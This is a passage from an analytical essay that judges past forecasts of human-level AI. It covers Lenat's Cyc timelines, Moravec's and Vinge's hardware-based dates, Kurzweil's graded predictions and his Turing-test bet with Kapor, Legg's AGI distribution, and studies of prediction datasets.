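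The table gives the main dates. The 1985, 1989, 1990 and 1995 forecasts are from Lenat's own publications, and the others are from the press.

| Year of forecast | What would happen | Due | Years to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Encyclopedia articles encoded, Cyc ready for use | 1993 | 8 |
| 1989 | Crossover from hand entry to learning | September 1994 | 5 |
| 1990 | Knowledge pump primed | 1995 | 5 |
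| 1995 | Learning by reading and discovery | By 2005 | Up to 10 |
| 1997–98 | A "generally intelligent artifact" | 2020 or 2025 | 22 to 28 |
| 2001 | Cyc has learned everything people collectively know | 2011 | 10 |
| 2002 | Cyc knows 100 million things | 2007 | 5 |
| 2016 | Cyc is essentially finished | Already | 0 |

Up to 1990 the project seemed to be running only a little late, since five years of work had brought the goal three years closer. But in 1995 the learning stage was expected to be as much as ten years away, twice as far as in 1990.

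In his 1995 report, Lenat wrote that he had always expected learning to begin in the mid-1990s, that the Cyc team was "now moving toward the transition point", and that its hopes for the next ten years were "very high". Those hopes are hard to score, but he was more specific about applications. He thought that in a decade Cyc could help with "content-checking", where a word processor would flag places where an author had promised to discuss something later and never did. He also expected software to flesh out incomplete drafts of email, and then of much freer kinds of writing early in the 21st century. Computers now do both, but these abilities arrived well after 2005, and Cyc isn't what made them common.

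Lenat's next forecasts depended on volunteers teaching Cyc over the internet. By 2001 Cyc had about 1.5 million assertions (its facts and rules), and he planned to open part of it to the public. He expected 10 million assertions in 2002 and 100 million by 2007, roughly what he thought a typical person knows. The Kurzweil Library's *Firm aims to ‘computerize’ common sense* (2002), a summary of a CNN report, gives the same figure of 100 million in five years and quotes Lenat as saying that "it's difficult to predict the course thereafter". Yet in 2001 he had drawn Thompson a graph of that later period, on which Cyc would have read everything and talked to everyone willing to teach it by about 2011. In June 2002 he told the Los Angeles Times, "We stand on the threshold of success."

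To get from 1.5 million assertions to 100 million in six years, Cyc would have had to double every year. It reached about 30 million by 2022, doubling roughly every five years. At that pace it would reach 100 million around 2030, more than twenty years late. Volunteers supplied far less knowledge than Lenat had counted on. In 2005 Cycorp, the company he had formed to carry on the work, launched an online game in which players marked statements as true or false, but it never left the test stage. The company stopped distributing the public version of Cyc in 2017.

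Lenat then became vaguer about dates. In a *Business Insider* interview, *The Most Ambitious Artificial Intelligence Project In The World* (2014), he compared his career to decades spent dragging a mattress out of the road so that other work could get past, and said the job was "not done by any means". Less than two years later, in MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), he gave "the doneness of Cyc" as a reason for selling it more widely. He said the knowledge left to add was mostly in specialist fields like finance and cancer medicine. Under the original plan, Cyc would be done when it could learn for itself, but there had been no public sign of that between the two articles. By 2016 Lenat seems to have meant that the hand-entered part was big enough to sell.

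When Douglas Lenat was a guest on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2021, Fridman accurately described Cyc as a system that "for close to 40 years, and still today, has sought to solve" the problem of common sense.

### How confident was he?

Lenat sometimes put the odds of success very low. *The Winner of a Twenty-Year Bet* (2010), a student's blog post about him, ends with a quotation from Lenat, who asks how many people ever get "a 2 to 10 percent chance of dramatically affecting the way the world works" and says that anyone who does should take it. In 1995 he wrote that he and Mary Shepherd had begun the work "knowing we had little chance of success, but seeing no alternative but to try".

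Someone who gives a project a 2 to 10% chance has made a good forecast if it fails, with an excellent Brier score of between 0.0004 and 0.01. Working on a project with those odds can also be sensible if success would be valuable enough. On this view, Lenat knowingly took a long shot, and the blog post's title correctly describes Cyc as a twenty-year bet.

He didn't attach these odds to his dates. When the project had used $60 million and 600 person-years, Stanford Magazine quoted him as saying that Cyc "will underlie almost all applications that people run on computers". In 1989 he had expected that by about 2000 nobody would consider owning a computer without Cyc on it. If he privately thought the chance was 10%, "will" was the wrong word, and investors and reporters could not know how much to discount it. He may have meant that Cyc was unlikely to succeed in 1984 but that the odds improved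 as the team solved its technical problems. That would be consistent, but then his confident statements in 1995 and 2002 were real forecasts and should count against him.

*Doug Lenat*, a chapter in Shasha and Lazere's book of profiles of computer scientists, describes critics who thought Lenat was following classical AI into a dead end, and others who were indignant that anybody would try to build a system like Cyc before working out the theory. Shasha and Lazere add that people had attacked them just for including him.

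### What the money and effort produced

By 2022 Cyc held about 30 million assertions and had taken about $200 million and 2,000 person-years to build. In 1986 Lenat had predicted at least 1,000 person-years and probably double that, which was an impressive forecast of the effort. He had also said that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules, and it ended up with about a hundred times as many assertions.

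The failure is more informative because the project passed most of the sizes at which Lenat had expected its learning to take off. If the money had run out at 200,000 rules, his supporters could have said that nobody had tested his theory. In the 1995 report he described the plan as entering a million axioms by hand to serve as a "critical mass", and reported on the same pages that the team had entered about a million. A 1991 *Scientific American* article had put the point where Cyc would learn more easily by reading at about 10 million facts, and Cyc passed that too. But it never began to learn from the world's writing without human help.

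Lenat called the number of assertions "a red herring", because one general rule can replace many particular ones. Cyc covered about a thousand occupations. Stating separately that surgeons are rarely masons, that doctors are rarely plumbers, and so on for every pair would have taken up to a million rules. Instead, the staff entered one rule that two occupations usually have little overlap unless one is a type of the other, plus about a thousand rules like "Surgeons are doctors". A small, well-organised knowledge base could therefore hold more knowledge than a large, clumsy one. He was right about that, but it also undermines his own forecast of 2002, which concerned only the number of things Cyc would know.

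After about 2015, the cost of adding an assertion to Cyc seems to have fallen to roughly a seventh of what it had been. This is the one hint that Cyc's existing knowledge was making new knowledge easier to enter, but it is at least as likely that the new assertions were simpler. By then the company was mostly writing down customers' business rules, which are easier to formalise than the difference between a statue and a lump of bronze. Either way, a sevenfold saving over three decades is well short of Cyc learning on its own.

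Cyc's reasoning ability is hard to judge because Cycorp did not test it on the public benchmarks used for other AI systems. This is probably the most serious gap in the evidence. A benchmark would have provided a criterion for deciding whether Cyc was "primed" or "done." Without one, nobody outside the company could show whether Lenat was right when he announced in 2016 that Cyc was finished.

The public evidence about Cyc's use is thin and mixed. Until 2001, the search engine Lycos used Cyc to work out which meaning of a search term people had in mind. The Cleveland Clinic worked with it on finding patients for medical studies. Someone who appears to have worked at Cycorp wrote anonymously that its successes had come in narrow fields with a lot of data and many simple inferences to make. For example, if Alice and Bob worked on the same project at the same time, they have probably met. Cyc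 could search thousands of people for such links in seconds, while a person would need weeks. Another anonymous writer, who had watched Cyc tackle real problems, was much more critical, writing that its performance on tests like the SAT seemed to level off well below human level as more time and money went into it, and that one slightly wrong fact could make a whole chain of reasoning fail. Neither writer gave any figures.

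Cycorp has at least survived, unlike most AI companies of the 1980s. Before 2010, perhaps half its money came from military and intelligence agencies. Since about 2016, all of it has come from commercial work. Its products look a lot like the expert systems and database tools that other companies sell.

*One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* repeats machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos's description of Cyc as "the most notorious failure in the history of AI". Domingos belongs to the rival camp, and "notorious" is unkind to a company that was covering its own costs. But Cyc did fail by the standard Lenat set himself, which was a system that would learn by reading from the mid-1990s.

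### Common sense from machine learning

In 2016 Lenat told MIT Technology Review that programs that excel at chess and Go are very different from programs able to have "prolonged conversations that cause you to make decisions involving human life". He thought machine learning would stay flawed without some hand-coded knowledge. Within about seven years, people were having prolonged conversations with machine-learning systems about their health, legal problems and many other subjects. At the end of his life, Lenat addressed whether people should trust the answers these systems give.

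These systems, called large language models, start with no facts and learn by predicting the next word in an enormous quantity of text. Further training makes them answer questions helpfully. Nobody enters common-sense facts by hand, such as that dead people stay dead. Yet today's chatbots can usually tell who "they" refers to in both of Lenat's sentences about the police, and can explain why Wellington might have grieved for Napoleon.

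This is a bigger problem for Lenat's theory than Cyc's missed deadlines. He argued that knowledge had to be entered by hand because learning happens "at the fringe of what one already knows", so a machine that knows nothing can't learn common sense from text. Learning does roughly work this way in people, but a language model can learn from a sentence without understanding it. At first it learns only which words are frequent, then which ones go together, then grammar, and each of these makes the next easier to learn. Its learning does build on what it already knows, but it can start from much less than Lenat thought. He was also wrong that common sense is missing from text because writers leave it out. They rarely state that people must be awake to eat, but they often describe people waking up and then having breakfast, and almost never the reverse.

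Lenat had better grounds in 1995 for believing that only hand-coded knowledge would do. Nobody then had enough computing power or digital text to try statistical methods properly, and those of the day did fail on sentences like his. He also allowed that he might be wrong. In the 1995 report he asked how far people could get with something simpler than Cyc, answered "Nobody knows", and said that the question would be "settled empirically". It is harder to defend how little he changed his mind as the results came in. In 2019 he still suggested to the scientist Stephen Wolfram that Cyc, combined with Wolfram's question-answering system, could solve a set of puzzles built on ambiguous pronouns. In March 2020 he pointed out that the latest language models still did worse than people on a larger set of such puzzles. That was true at the time, but it soon stopped being evidence that only hand-coded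 knowledge would do.

Lenat used to call methods like these a "free lunch", meaning that their users hoped to get intelligence without the hard work. But by 2023 training a single large model could cost around $100 million, half of what Cyc had cost in almost forty years. Most of that money bought computing, which engineers could keep buying more of, whereas Cyc needed trained people to think through common-sense facts.

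Lenat predicted that a machine would learn by reading, converse, and help people write, and that a generally intelligent artifact might exist by 2025. Machines began to do most of these things in the early 2020s, so one could argue that he was nearly right. A generous judge might even count the best chatbots of 2025 as generally intelligent, though many researchers would object, and the chatbots fell short of the standard of human-level AI used here. But Lenat's earlier dates were forecasts about Cyc, and he based them entirely on the expectation that hand-entered knowledge would reach a critical mass. If the 2025 date turns out roughly right because of a method he thought couldn't work, he was lucky and deserves little credit as a forecaster.

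By 2016, the missed dates of 1995, 2005, 2007 and 2011 were good evidence against Cyc. They were much weaker evidence that a machine with everyday common sense was still many decades away, because most of the people trying to build one had stopped using Lenat's method years before.

Lenat gave his own reply in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), written with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models. Marcus was already sympathetic. In 2016 he had told MIT Technology Review that the company selling Cyc was interesting because it was addressing weaknesses in the popular approaches. He and Lenat accepted that language models' abilities are often uncanny, but objected that the models produce text that is plausible but not necessarily correct, and that nobody can follow how they arrived at it. Cyc can list every step behind a conclusion and the source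 of each fact, so a person can check the argument for errors. They proposed combining the two, so that a system like Cyc would catch a language model's false statements and supply it with reliable knowledge. Lenat had made a similar case in another talk, *Computers versus Common Sense* (2022), where he compared neural networks to the quick, usually adequate thinking once credited to the right half of the brain, and Cyc to the slow, logical thinking of the left.

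Lenat held this view before language models overtook him. In 1995 he guessed that the most powerful systems would be hybrids, and suggested that Cyc could run after a statistical program had finished and perform "a final sanity check" on the result. At the time, he also saw Cyc as the only way for a machine to get common sense. By 2023 that purpose had largely gone, and he was defending Cyc's role as a checker.

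Lenat may turn out to be right about the first claim. Language models do state falsehoods confidently, and a checkable chain of reasoning is useful where mistakes have serious consequences. But the claim needs a test showing that a model makes fewer errors with Cyc attached than without it, or than with some cheaper check, and Cycorp has not published one. Lenat died in 2023, the year the paper came out.

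## What did futurists and AGI researchers predict for 2000 to 2029?

While Lenat's staff typed in facts, other forecasters predicted when human-level AI would arrive without saying much about what the program would contain. They estimated how much computing the brain does, then projected the falling price of computing to find the year when a machine that powerful would be cheap. Hans Moravec, the roboticist who reported McCarthy's ten-year goal, did this most carefully. Vernor Vinge, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg all relied on some version of this method.

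### Moravec's retina

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Scientists understood it fairly well, and robot vision programs did a similar job, so he could compare the two:

1. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
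3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it should take about 100 million MIPS to match.
4. Humanlike machines will make economic sense when their "brains" cost about $1,000. In 1990, that bought 1 MIPS.

Getting from 1 MIPS to 100 million MIPS takes nearly 27 doublings. Moravec thought computers had doubled in power every 18 months in the 1980s and were doubling every 12 months by the late 1990s. Computers would reach 100 million MIPS in 2030 at the slower rate and in 2017 at the faster one. He wrote that home computers would have that much power "before 2030".

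Step 3 is shaky. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), a short history of his own dates, Moravec says he had earlier scaled up by the number of neurons instead of by volume, and got a figure one-tenth as large. Scaling by volume also implies that an elephant's brain would need about three times as much computing as a person's. But at those doubling rates, a tenfold error moves the date by only three to five years.

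Moravec also checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, which played chess with the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that estimate. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, since Moravec would probably have found a tenth or a hundredth plausible too.

Moravec's most important assumption was his claim that AI programs improve at about the pace at which researchers get faster machines. He needed it because his arithmetic gave a date only for the hardware, not for what anyone would be able to make it do. At 1 MIPS, vision programs could track a white line, and at 100 MIPS they could follow a road. At 10 MIPS, programs for reading print relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters, but above 100 MIPS they could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Moravec also used the claim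 to explain why the founders' predictions had failed. From 1960 to 1990, computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but the typical AI program still ran on about 1 MIPS.

The economist Robin Hanson questioned this in a published exchange with Moravec (Hanson and Moravec 1998). He asked why, if the typical researcher's computer determines the pace of progress, we shouldn't give supercomputers to a few researchers and fire the rest. Moravec's examples can't settle the question, because researchers in the 1990s had both better ideas and faster computers, and he had no case where only one of the two improved.

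Moravec gave a later and vaguer date for human-level abilities than for the hardware. He pictured human skills as a landscape that computers were slowly flooding: arithmetic was already under water, chess was in the foothills, and hand-eye coordination and social interaction were among the peaks. He expected the peaks to flood "within another half century", or by about 2048. Anyone who quotes him as promising human-level AI in the 2020s is using his date for the hardware.

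His earlier dates had depended on who would pay. In 1974 he thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could produce enough computing power in about ten years. His 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* suggested human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade". By the end of the 1970s he did not expect such a programme, and estimated that a supercomputer would take about 20 years if people worked as hard on it as the weapons laboratories did on theirs. In the 1980s he predicted a $10,000 machine by 2020 or 2030. In 1998 he raised the power required tenfold and lowered the price to a tenth, but kept about the same date because computing had been getting cheaper faster than he expected.

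The hardware forecast has turned out well. A top consumer graphics card of 2025 does about 100 trillion simple operations per second, which is Moravec's figure, and sold for about $2,000. (It does so only on tasks that split into many parallel parts, as neural networks do.)

Moravec was wrong about which machines would come first. He thought nobody would tie up a $20 million computer to imitate one person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". AI companies now spend far more than that to train a single model, for a reason he gave in the same paper. He expected big computers "at the factory" to learn once and pass the results to any number of cheaper machines.

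### Vinge's thirty years

Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science fiction writer, wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that within thirty years "we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence", and that the human era would end shortly after. He made this prediction at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He thought superhuman intelligence might come from computers, close links between people and computers, or biological improvements to the human mind. He said he based the date largely on the "amazingly steady" progress of hardware, but he didn't work through a calculation like Moravec's.

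The thirty years ended in March 2023, and nobody had built a superhuman intelligence. It would be too generous to defend the prediction on the grounds that Vinge predicted only the "technological means" to build one. If someone built one in 2028 with the chips and methods of 2023, the prediction would then have come true years before anyone noticed. Vinge also said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. That range is still open, and it is the better statement to judge him by because it shows how uncertain he was.

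The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an argument like Moravec's for a slightly later date. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) compared estimates of the brain's processing power with the growth of hardware, and argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the 21st century, or by about 2033.

### Kurzweil's report card

In a 2005 book, Kurzweil expected computers to pass the Turing test "by the end of the 2020s". AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* sets out his argument that the software needed to turn hardware into ability would come from studying the brain. The resolution of brain scans was doubling every year, and he thought working models of the brain would soon follow.

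The designers of today's chatbots took little from the brain beyond the loose idea of a network of neurons, and they didn't work from brain scans. If a machine passes the Turing test by 2029, Kurzweil will deserve credit for expecting cheap computing to matter so much, but not for his argument about brain scanning.

Kurzweil has a longer record than most forecasters, because his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Most of these predictions concern everyday technology. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong divided the 2009 chapter into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to grade them on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, graded more harshly. Armstrong later repeated the exercise for 2019 with 105 statements and 34 volunteers. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were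 Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the results. The table counts "weakly true" as right and "weakly false" as wrong.

| Year described | Graded by | Right | Undecided or partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| 2009 | Nine volunteers | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 10% | 67% |

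In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil grades his own 147 predictions for 2009. He marks 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partly correct and three as wrong. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports an earlier count of 108 predictions, 89 of them entirely correct.

The gap between 86% and 42% comes partly from how he interprets his own predictions. He marks as true his prediction that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" because people carry phones in shirt pockets and wear music players as pins. He also counts music players and cameras as portable computers, which supports his prediction that most portable computers would have no keyboard. These readings aren't absurd, but few people in 1999 would have understood the predictions that way.

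He is also lenient about dates. He graded predictions "essentially correct" if he thought they were only a few years from coming true, on the grounds that the book made predictions for decades and not for single years. By that rule, he might count his 2029 prediction as a success if a machine passed the Turing test in 2032.

The volunteers' figures also have problems. One of Armstrong's statements was that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, and the next was that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, which gives the pair a score of 50%, but pointed out that the second was trivial. Armstrong says even 30% is much better than chance, but nobody knows what chance would be for statements like these. A better comparison would be another forecaster's list from 1999, graded the same way.

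Even so, the volunteers had much less reason than Kurzweil to judge his predictions generously, and both groups found fewer than half of them correct. Most people still hear Kurzweil's own figure. Luu's review of several futurists' records, *futurist predictions*, quotes it being repeated by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil.

The 2019 volunteers were unanimous on only five statements, all of which they judged false. Most of these were about virtual reality, including one about a "fully convincing" artificial sense of touch. Kurzweil did better on software. A commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out in 2020 that speech recognition and translation apps had become good only in the last few years of the decade, and that the methods of 1999 gave little reason to expect this. Kurzweil's success here is a mildly encouraging sign for his 2029 date,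 which is mainly about software.

Some readers who think Kurzweil's predictions are merely late put the delay at about ten years, which would move the 2029 Turing test to 2039. Others think everything takes twice as long as he expects. Counting from 1999, that would move the test to 2059.

### The bet with Kapor

The bet is much easier to judge than the book because Kurzweil and Kapor agreed on detailed rules in 2002. Kapor says no computer will pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. If he is right, $20,000 goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, and otherwise it goes to the Kurzweil Foundation (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*).

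Under *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), three judges each hold typed conversations with one computer and three people, without knowing which is which. Every conversation lasts two hours, so one trial takes 24 hours of interviews. The people try to seem as human as possible, and everyone may lie about their life. The computer has to pass two tests:

- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
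- Each judge also ranks the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three people.

The second test is useful because a judge might call all four candidates human but still find one of them slightly odd. If the three judges rank the computer 1, 1 and 2, its median rank is 1, and it will probably fail even if all three called it human.

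The rules require at least three trials in each session but don't say whether the computer must pass all, most or just one of them. A committee could settle this, with one member representing each man and a third chosen to hold a middle position. If a machine passes one trial in three in 2029, the $20,000 will depend on the third member's vote.

In 2014 contest organisers announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil rejected the result, though he could have claimed it as a win, and posted a transcript to show how weak the program was, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). He expected many dubious claims before a real pass.

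No test under the full rules is on public record, so the bet is still open. In September 2025, the 524 forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of beating Kapor. Metaculus' median date for an AI to pass a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test was April 2029, which implies only a little better than even odds by the end of that year. The forecasters may think the bet's rules are easier to satisfy, or different people may have answered the two questions.

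### Goertzel, Legg and Hall

According to Frontier Voices' *Shane Legg*, Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg came up with the name "artificial general intelligence" while looking for a book title, though a 1997 paper on nanotechnology security had already used the phrase. Both men were trying to build AGI and gave early dates for it.

In 2006, Goertzel gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". Reporting from a conference three years later, The New Atlantis (2009) wrote that he said he had seven years left, though the ten-year estimate had applied only "if we really tried". The deadline passed in 2016. Nearly twenty years after the talk, Chace's *Never work with children or animals … or humans* presents Goertzel's view that we could have had AGI by now if we had tried.

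This prediction is hard to refute, because Goertzel didn't say how much money or how many people would count as trying. If the spending of the 2020s counts, the ten years may have started only recently. He has since made a prediction without that condition. TechRadar's *Well, the end of aging and death wouldn't be bad* reports that he expects human-level AI in three to five years. It shows him speaking at a 2024 event, so the predicted date falls between about 2027 and 2029.

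Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, gave the most carefully stated forecast of the group. Since about 1999, he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) replaced the single year with a probability distribution. The most likely year was still 2025, the mean was 2028, and he was 90% confident of a date between 2018 and 2036.

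Legg began with hardware, as Moravec had, and expected the fastest supercomputer to reach about 10¹⁸ calculations per second by 2020. A supercomputer first passed that mark on the standard ranking in 2022. But Legg concluded that computing power would probably not be the obstacle, and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. He was encouraged by good evidence from neuroscience that the brain learns partly from reward, in a way that resembles a known machine-learning method. The harder part was the cortex, the brain's outer layer. He guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce something that could do the cortex's job in an AGI, without waiting for neuroscientists to explain how the cortex works.

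Carl Shulman, commenting under the post, objected to the 90% figure. He wrote that people with similar knowledge disagreed strongly with Legg, so Legg needed to explain why they were wrong before being so sure. Legg replied that very few people followed both neuroscience and AI closely, and that those he had asked gave similar dates, though he admitted this was "quite likely a selection bias". Shulman's argument was stronger. Legg could be right about the date and still have had too little evidence in 2009 to rule out 2040 so firmly.

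Legg later described his forecast as a log-normal curve, which has a longer tail on the late side. With a peak in 2025 and an average of 2028, the curve has a median of about 2027, so it gave AGI about a 50% chance of existing by the end of 2026. Because those odds are about even, it is too early to call the forecast a success or a failure.

Frontier Voices says that in 2009 Legg gave even odds of "minimal AGI" by 2028, and that in December 2025 he put it one to five years away, probably about two. This slightly misstates his 2009 post, which gave 2028 as an average and predicted "roughly human level AGI". "Minimal AGI" is one of three levels he uses now. If that level is easier to reach, he has kept the date but is predicting a less difficult achievement.

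J. Storrs Hall's prediction was bolder, but it comes second-hand. Armstrong and Sotala cite a 2011 paper of his for the claim that AIs would replace scientists and other thinking professions within a decade, or by 2021. Scientists, lawyers and accountants were still working that year, so the claim as they report it was false. Hall is much milder in the abstract of *Further Reflections on the Timescale of AI* (2013), where he promises a revised version of some milestones that Ray Solomonoff, who attended the Dartmouth workshop, set out in 1985. Solomonoff's own ranges were very wide. Liu calculates in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* that he expected human-level AI in particular fields between 2001 and 2055.

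### Which dates are still open

| Prediction | Due | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Goertzel, 2006: singularity, if people really tried | 2016 | Passed, condition disputed |
| Hall, 2011: AIs replace thinking professions | 2021 | Passed, false |
| Vinge, 1993: means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023 | Passed, false on an ordinary reading |
| Moravec, 1998: brain-scale computing for $1,000 | Before 2030 | Nearly met |
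| Kurzweil, 2005: Turing test | End of 2029 | Open |
| Bostrom, 1998: superhuman AI | About 2033 | Open |
| Legg, 2009: roughly human-level AGI | 2018 to 2036 (90%) | Open |
| Moravec, 1998: machines match people's hardest skills | About 2048 | Open |

Kurzweil's date has gained the most credibility. In 2002 a computer that could keep up a two-hour conversation about anything seemed far off, but by 2025 forecasters expected one to win him the bet. Legg's forecast looks better too. He put nearly all his probability on human-level AI arriving before 2037, whereas the most-cited AI scientists, surveyed a few years after his post, gave a median date of 2050 for a 50% chance of it.

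At least one sceptic, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, has changed his mind. In 2009 he said that, for all he knew, superhuman AI might be thousands of years away. In *On being wrong about AI*, he writes that he should have taken more seriously the chance that AI would start to transform civilisation within about a decade. He had been right that nobody could calculate the date, but this uncertainty was just as good a reason to allow for an early one.

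Bostrom's and Moravec's later dates look better as well, though both ask for much more than conversation.

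## What do collections of predictions and the first survey show?

Simon, Kurzweil and Legg are well known partly because they gave striking dates, so their predictions are a poor guide to what AI researchers in general expected. A collection of published predictions is a better guide, and a survey is better still, because it includes people who would never have published a date. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala analysed a collection of 95 dated predictions. One of their main conclusions, that experts predict human-level AI no differently from amateurs, came from a misread spreadsheet. Most of their other findings hold up at least in part.

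### Turning statements into dates

The Singularity Institute, a research group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), commissioned Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature for predictions about AI. Armstrong then reduced each of the 95 dated predictions to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year a predictor had given a 50% chance, or the median prediction from a group. Some people had given dates only for a superintelligent machine or for one slightly below human level. He left those dates unchanged because there were few of either kind and about equal numbers of each.

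The predicted dates vary widely. Half fall by 2030, but seven are later than 2100, and predictions are often fifty years apart. This is the study's most reliable finding because it holds no matter when human-level AI arrives. If one person predicts 2020 and another predicts 2070, at least one of them is wrong by 25 years or more.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* is an edited version of the same collection. The group removed duplicates, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, survey results entered as if they were one person's view, and statements that weren't about general AI. It also added a few predictions, for a total of 65. The median predicted year stayed at 2030.

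AI Impacts also replaced Armstrong's midpoint rule. It used the earliest year by which each person implied that AI was more likely than not, and got a median of 2037. This rule can mislead too, because someone who says AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 counts as predicting 3000.

### Is it always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala found some support for the popular complaint that AI is always 15 to 25 years away, close enough to make the predictor's work seem relevant but too far off for anyone to prove them wrong during their current career. In their data, 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, but nearly two thirds fall outside that range.

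The cluster looks weaker after the data was edited. In 2016 Armstrong, apparently using AI Impacts' version of the data, found that 36% of the predictions were 10 to 25 years ahead. That was the same share as before, even though the new range was 50% wider and should have included more predictions.

Comparing older predictions with newer ones tests the "always" part. If predictors had been closing in on a fixed date, their predicted wait would have shrunk by a year every year. AI Impacts found almost no relationship between the year of a prediction and the length of the wait (a correlation of 0.13), and predictions from before and after 2000 look similar. This supports the complaint only weakly, because people made most of these predictions within twenty years of one another.

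Muehlhauser suggests a weaker version, that people who have no idea how long a technology will take may say 10 to 50 years. Less than 10 seems too soon if nobody can see a path to it, and more than 50 seems overconfident unless they can name an obstacle. He estimated by eye, from a chart of statements and surveys, that the median predicted date had moved later by about one year per calendar year.

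A forecaster can honestly keep saying, year after year, that human-level AI is twenty years away. Suppose the forecaster thinks it needs one discovery, with a 3.4% chance of being made in any given year. The chance that nobody makes it in twenty years is 0.966²⁰, or about 50%, so "twenty years" is a fair answer. It will still be a fair answer next year if the discovery hasn't been made. After forty years without the discovery, though, the forecaster should start to doubt the 3.4%, which implied only a 25% chance of such a long wait. This reasoning doesn't justify repeating the same number for someone who says that steady progress is bringing AI closer.

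The complaint is wrong about some important groups. Most respondents to the 1972 survey expected to wait more than twenty years. In the recent surveys of AI researchers, the median predicted date for machines that can do every task has moved earlier.

### Do predictors expect to live to see it?

A second complaint is that predictors place AI near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from dying. Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, named this the Maes-Garreau law in 2007. Armstrong and Sotala estimated the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these put AI within five years of the predictor's expected death. That is about what one would expect without such a law, since about nine would fall in that range if the 55 dates were spread evenly over the sixty years around the expected deaths.

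The predictors' ages provide a cleaner test of the law. If everyone expected to live to 80, the law implies that a 30-year-old would predict AI in fifty years and a 60-year-old in twenty, so predicted waits would get much shorter with age. AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017 between age and predicted wait, which is practically zero. Many people who predict AI in twenty years will live to find out if they were right, but they seem to choose that number without regard to their age.

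### The spreadsheet error

Armstrong and Sotala reported that 62 of the 95 predictions came from experts and 33 from non-experts, and that the two groups' predicted waits were almost identical. About a third of the experts' predictions and two fifths of the non-experts' were 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that there was no sign that experts added anything.

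The two groups were not experts and non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the published spreadsheet has no column for whether a person is an expert, but does have one for how the person arrived at the date. That column has eight possible entries, such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". Exactly 62 predictions are marked "expert authority", and 33 are marked something else. Sotala thought this was how the mistake had happened, and he and Armstrong agreed that the finding was an error.

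"Expert authority" seems to mean that a date rests on an expert's unexplained judgement, either the predictor's own or someone else's. An AI researcher who gave reasons could therefore be counted as a "non-expert", as Ben Goertzel was. The "experts" could include a journalist who repeated what researchers had told him, such as Brad Darrach, who wrote the *Life* article about Shakey. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good were in both groups, because the collection contained several predictions by each of them.

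The study roughly compared dates that came with reasons to dates that didn't, and they turned out to be similar. Grace doesn't think this means much, since Kurzweil gives about the same year whether or not he mentions hardware. But it may mean that the reasons people give have little effect on their dates. Muehlhauser similarly noticed in conversation that when he seemed to change someone's mind about part of their reasoning, their overall estimate rarely moved.

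After the correction, Armstrong compared four groups of people, which AI Impacts had sorted by what they work on. The table combines his percentages with AI Impacts' median dates.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
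| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

The groups are tiny. Armstrong's percentages would fit groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions, and if so, the 13% in the "Others" row is a single prediction. Still, the differences are large and point the opposite way from the original finding. The dates people predict do vary with what they work on, and AGI researchers' dates are closer to those of futurists than to those of other AI researchers.

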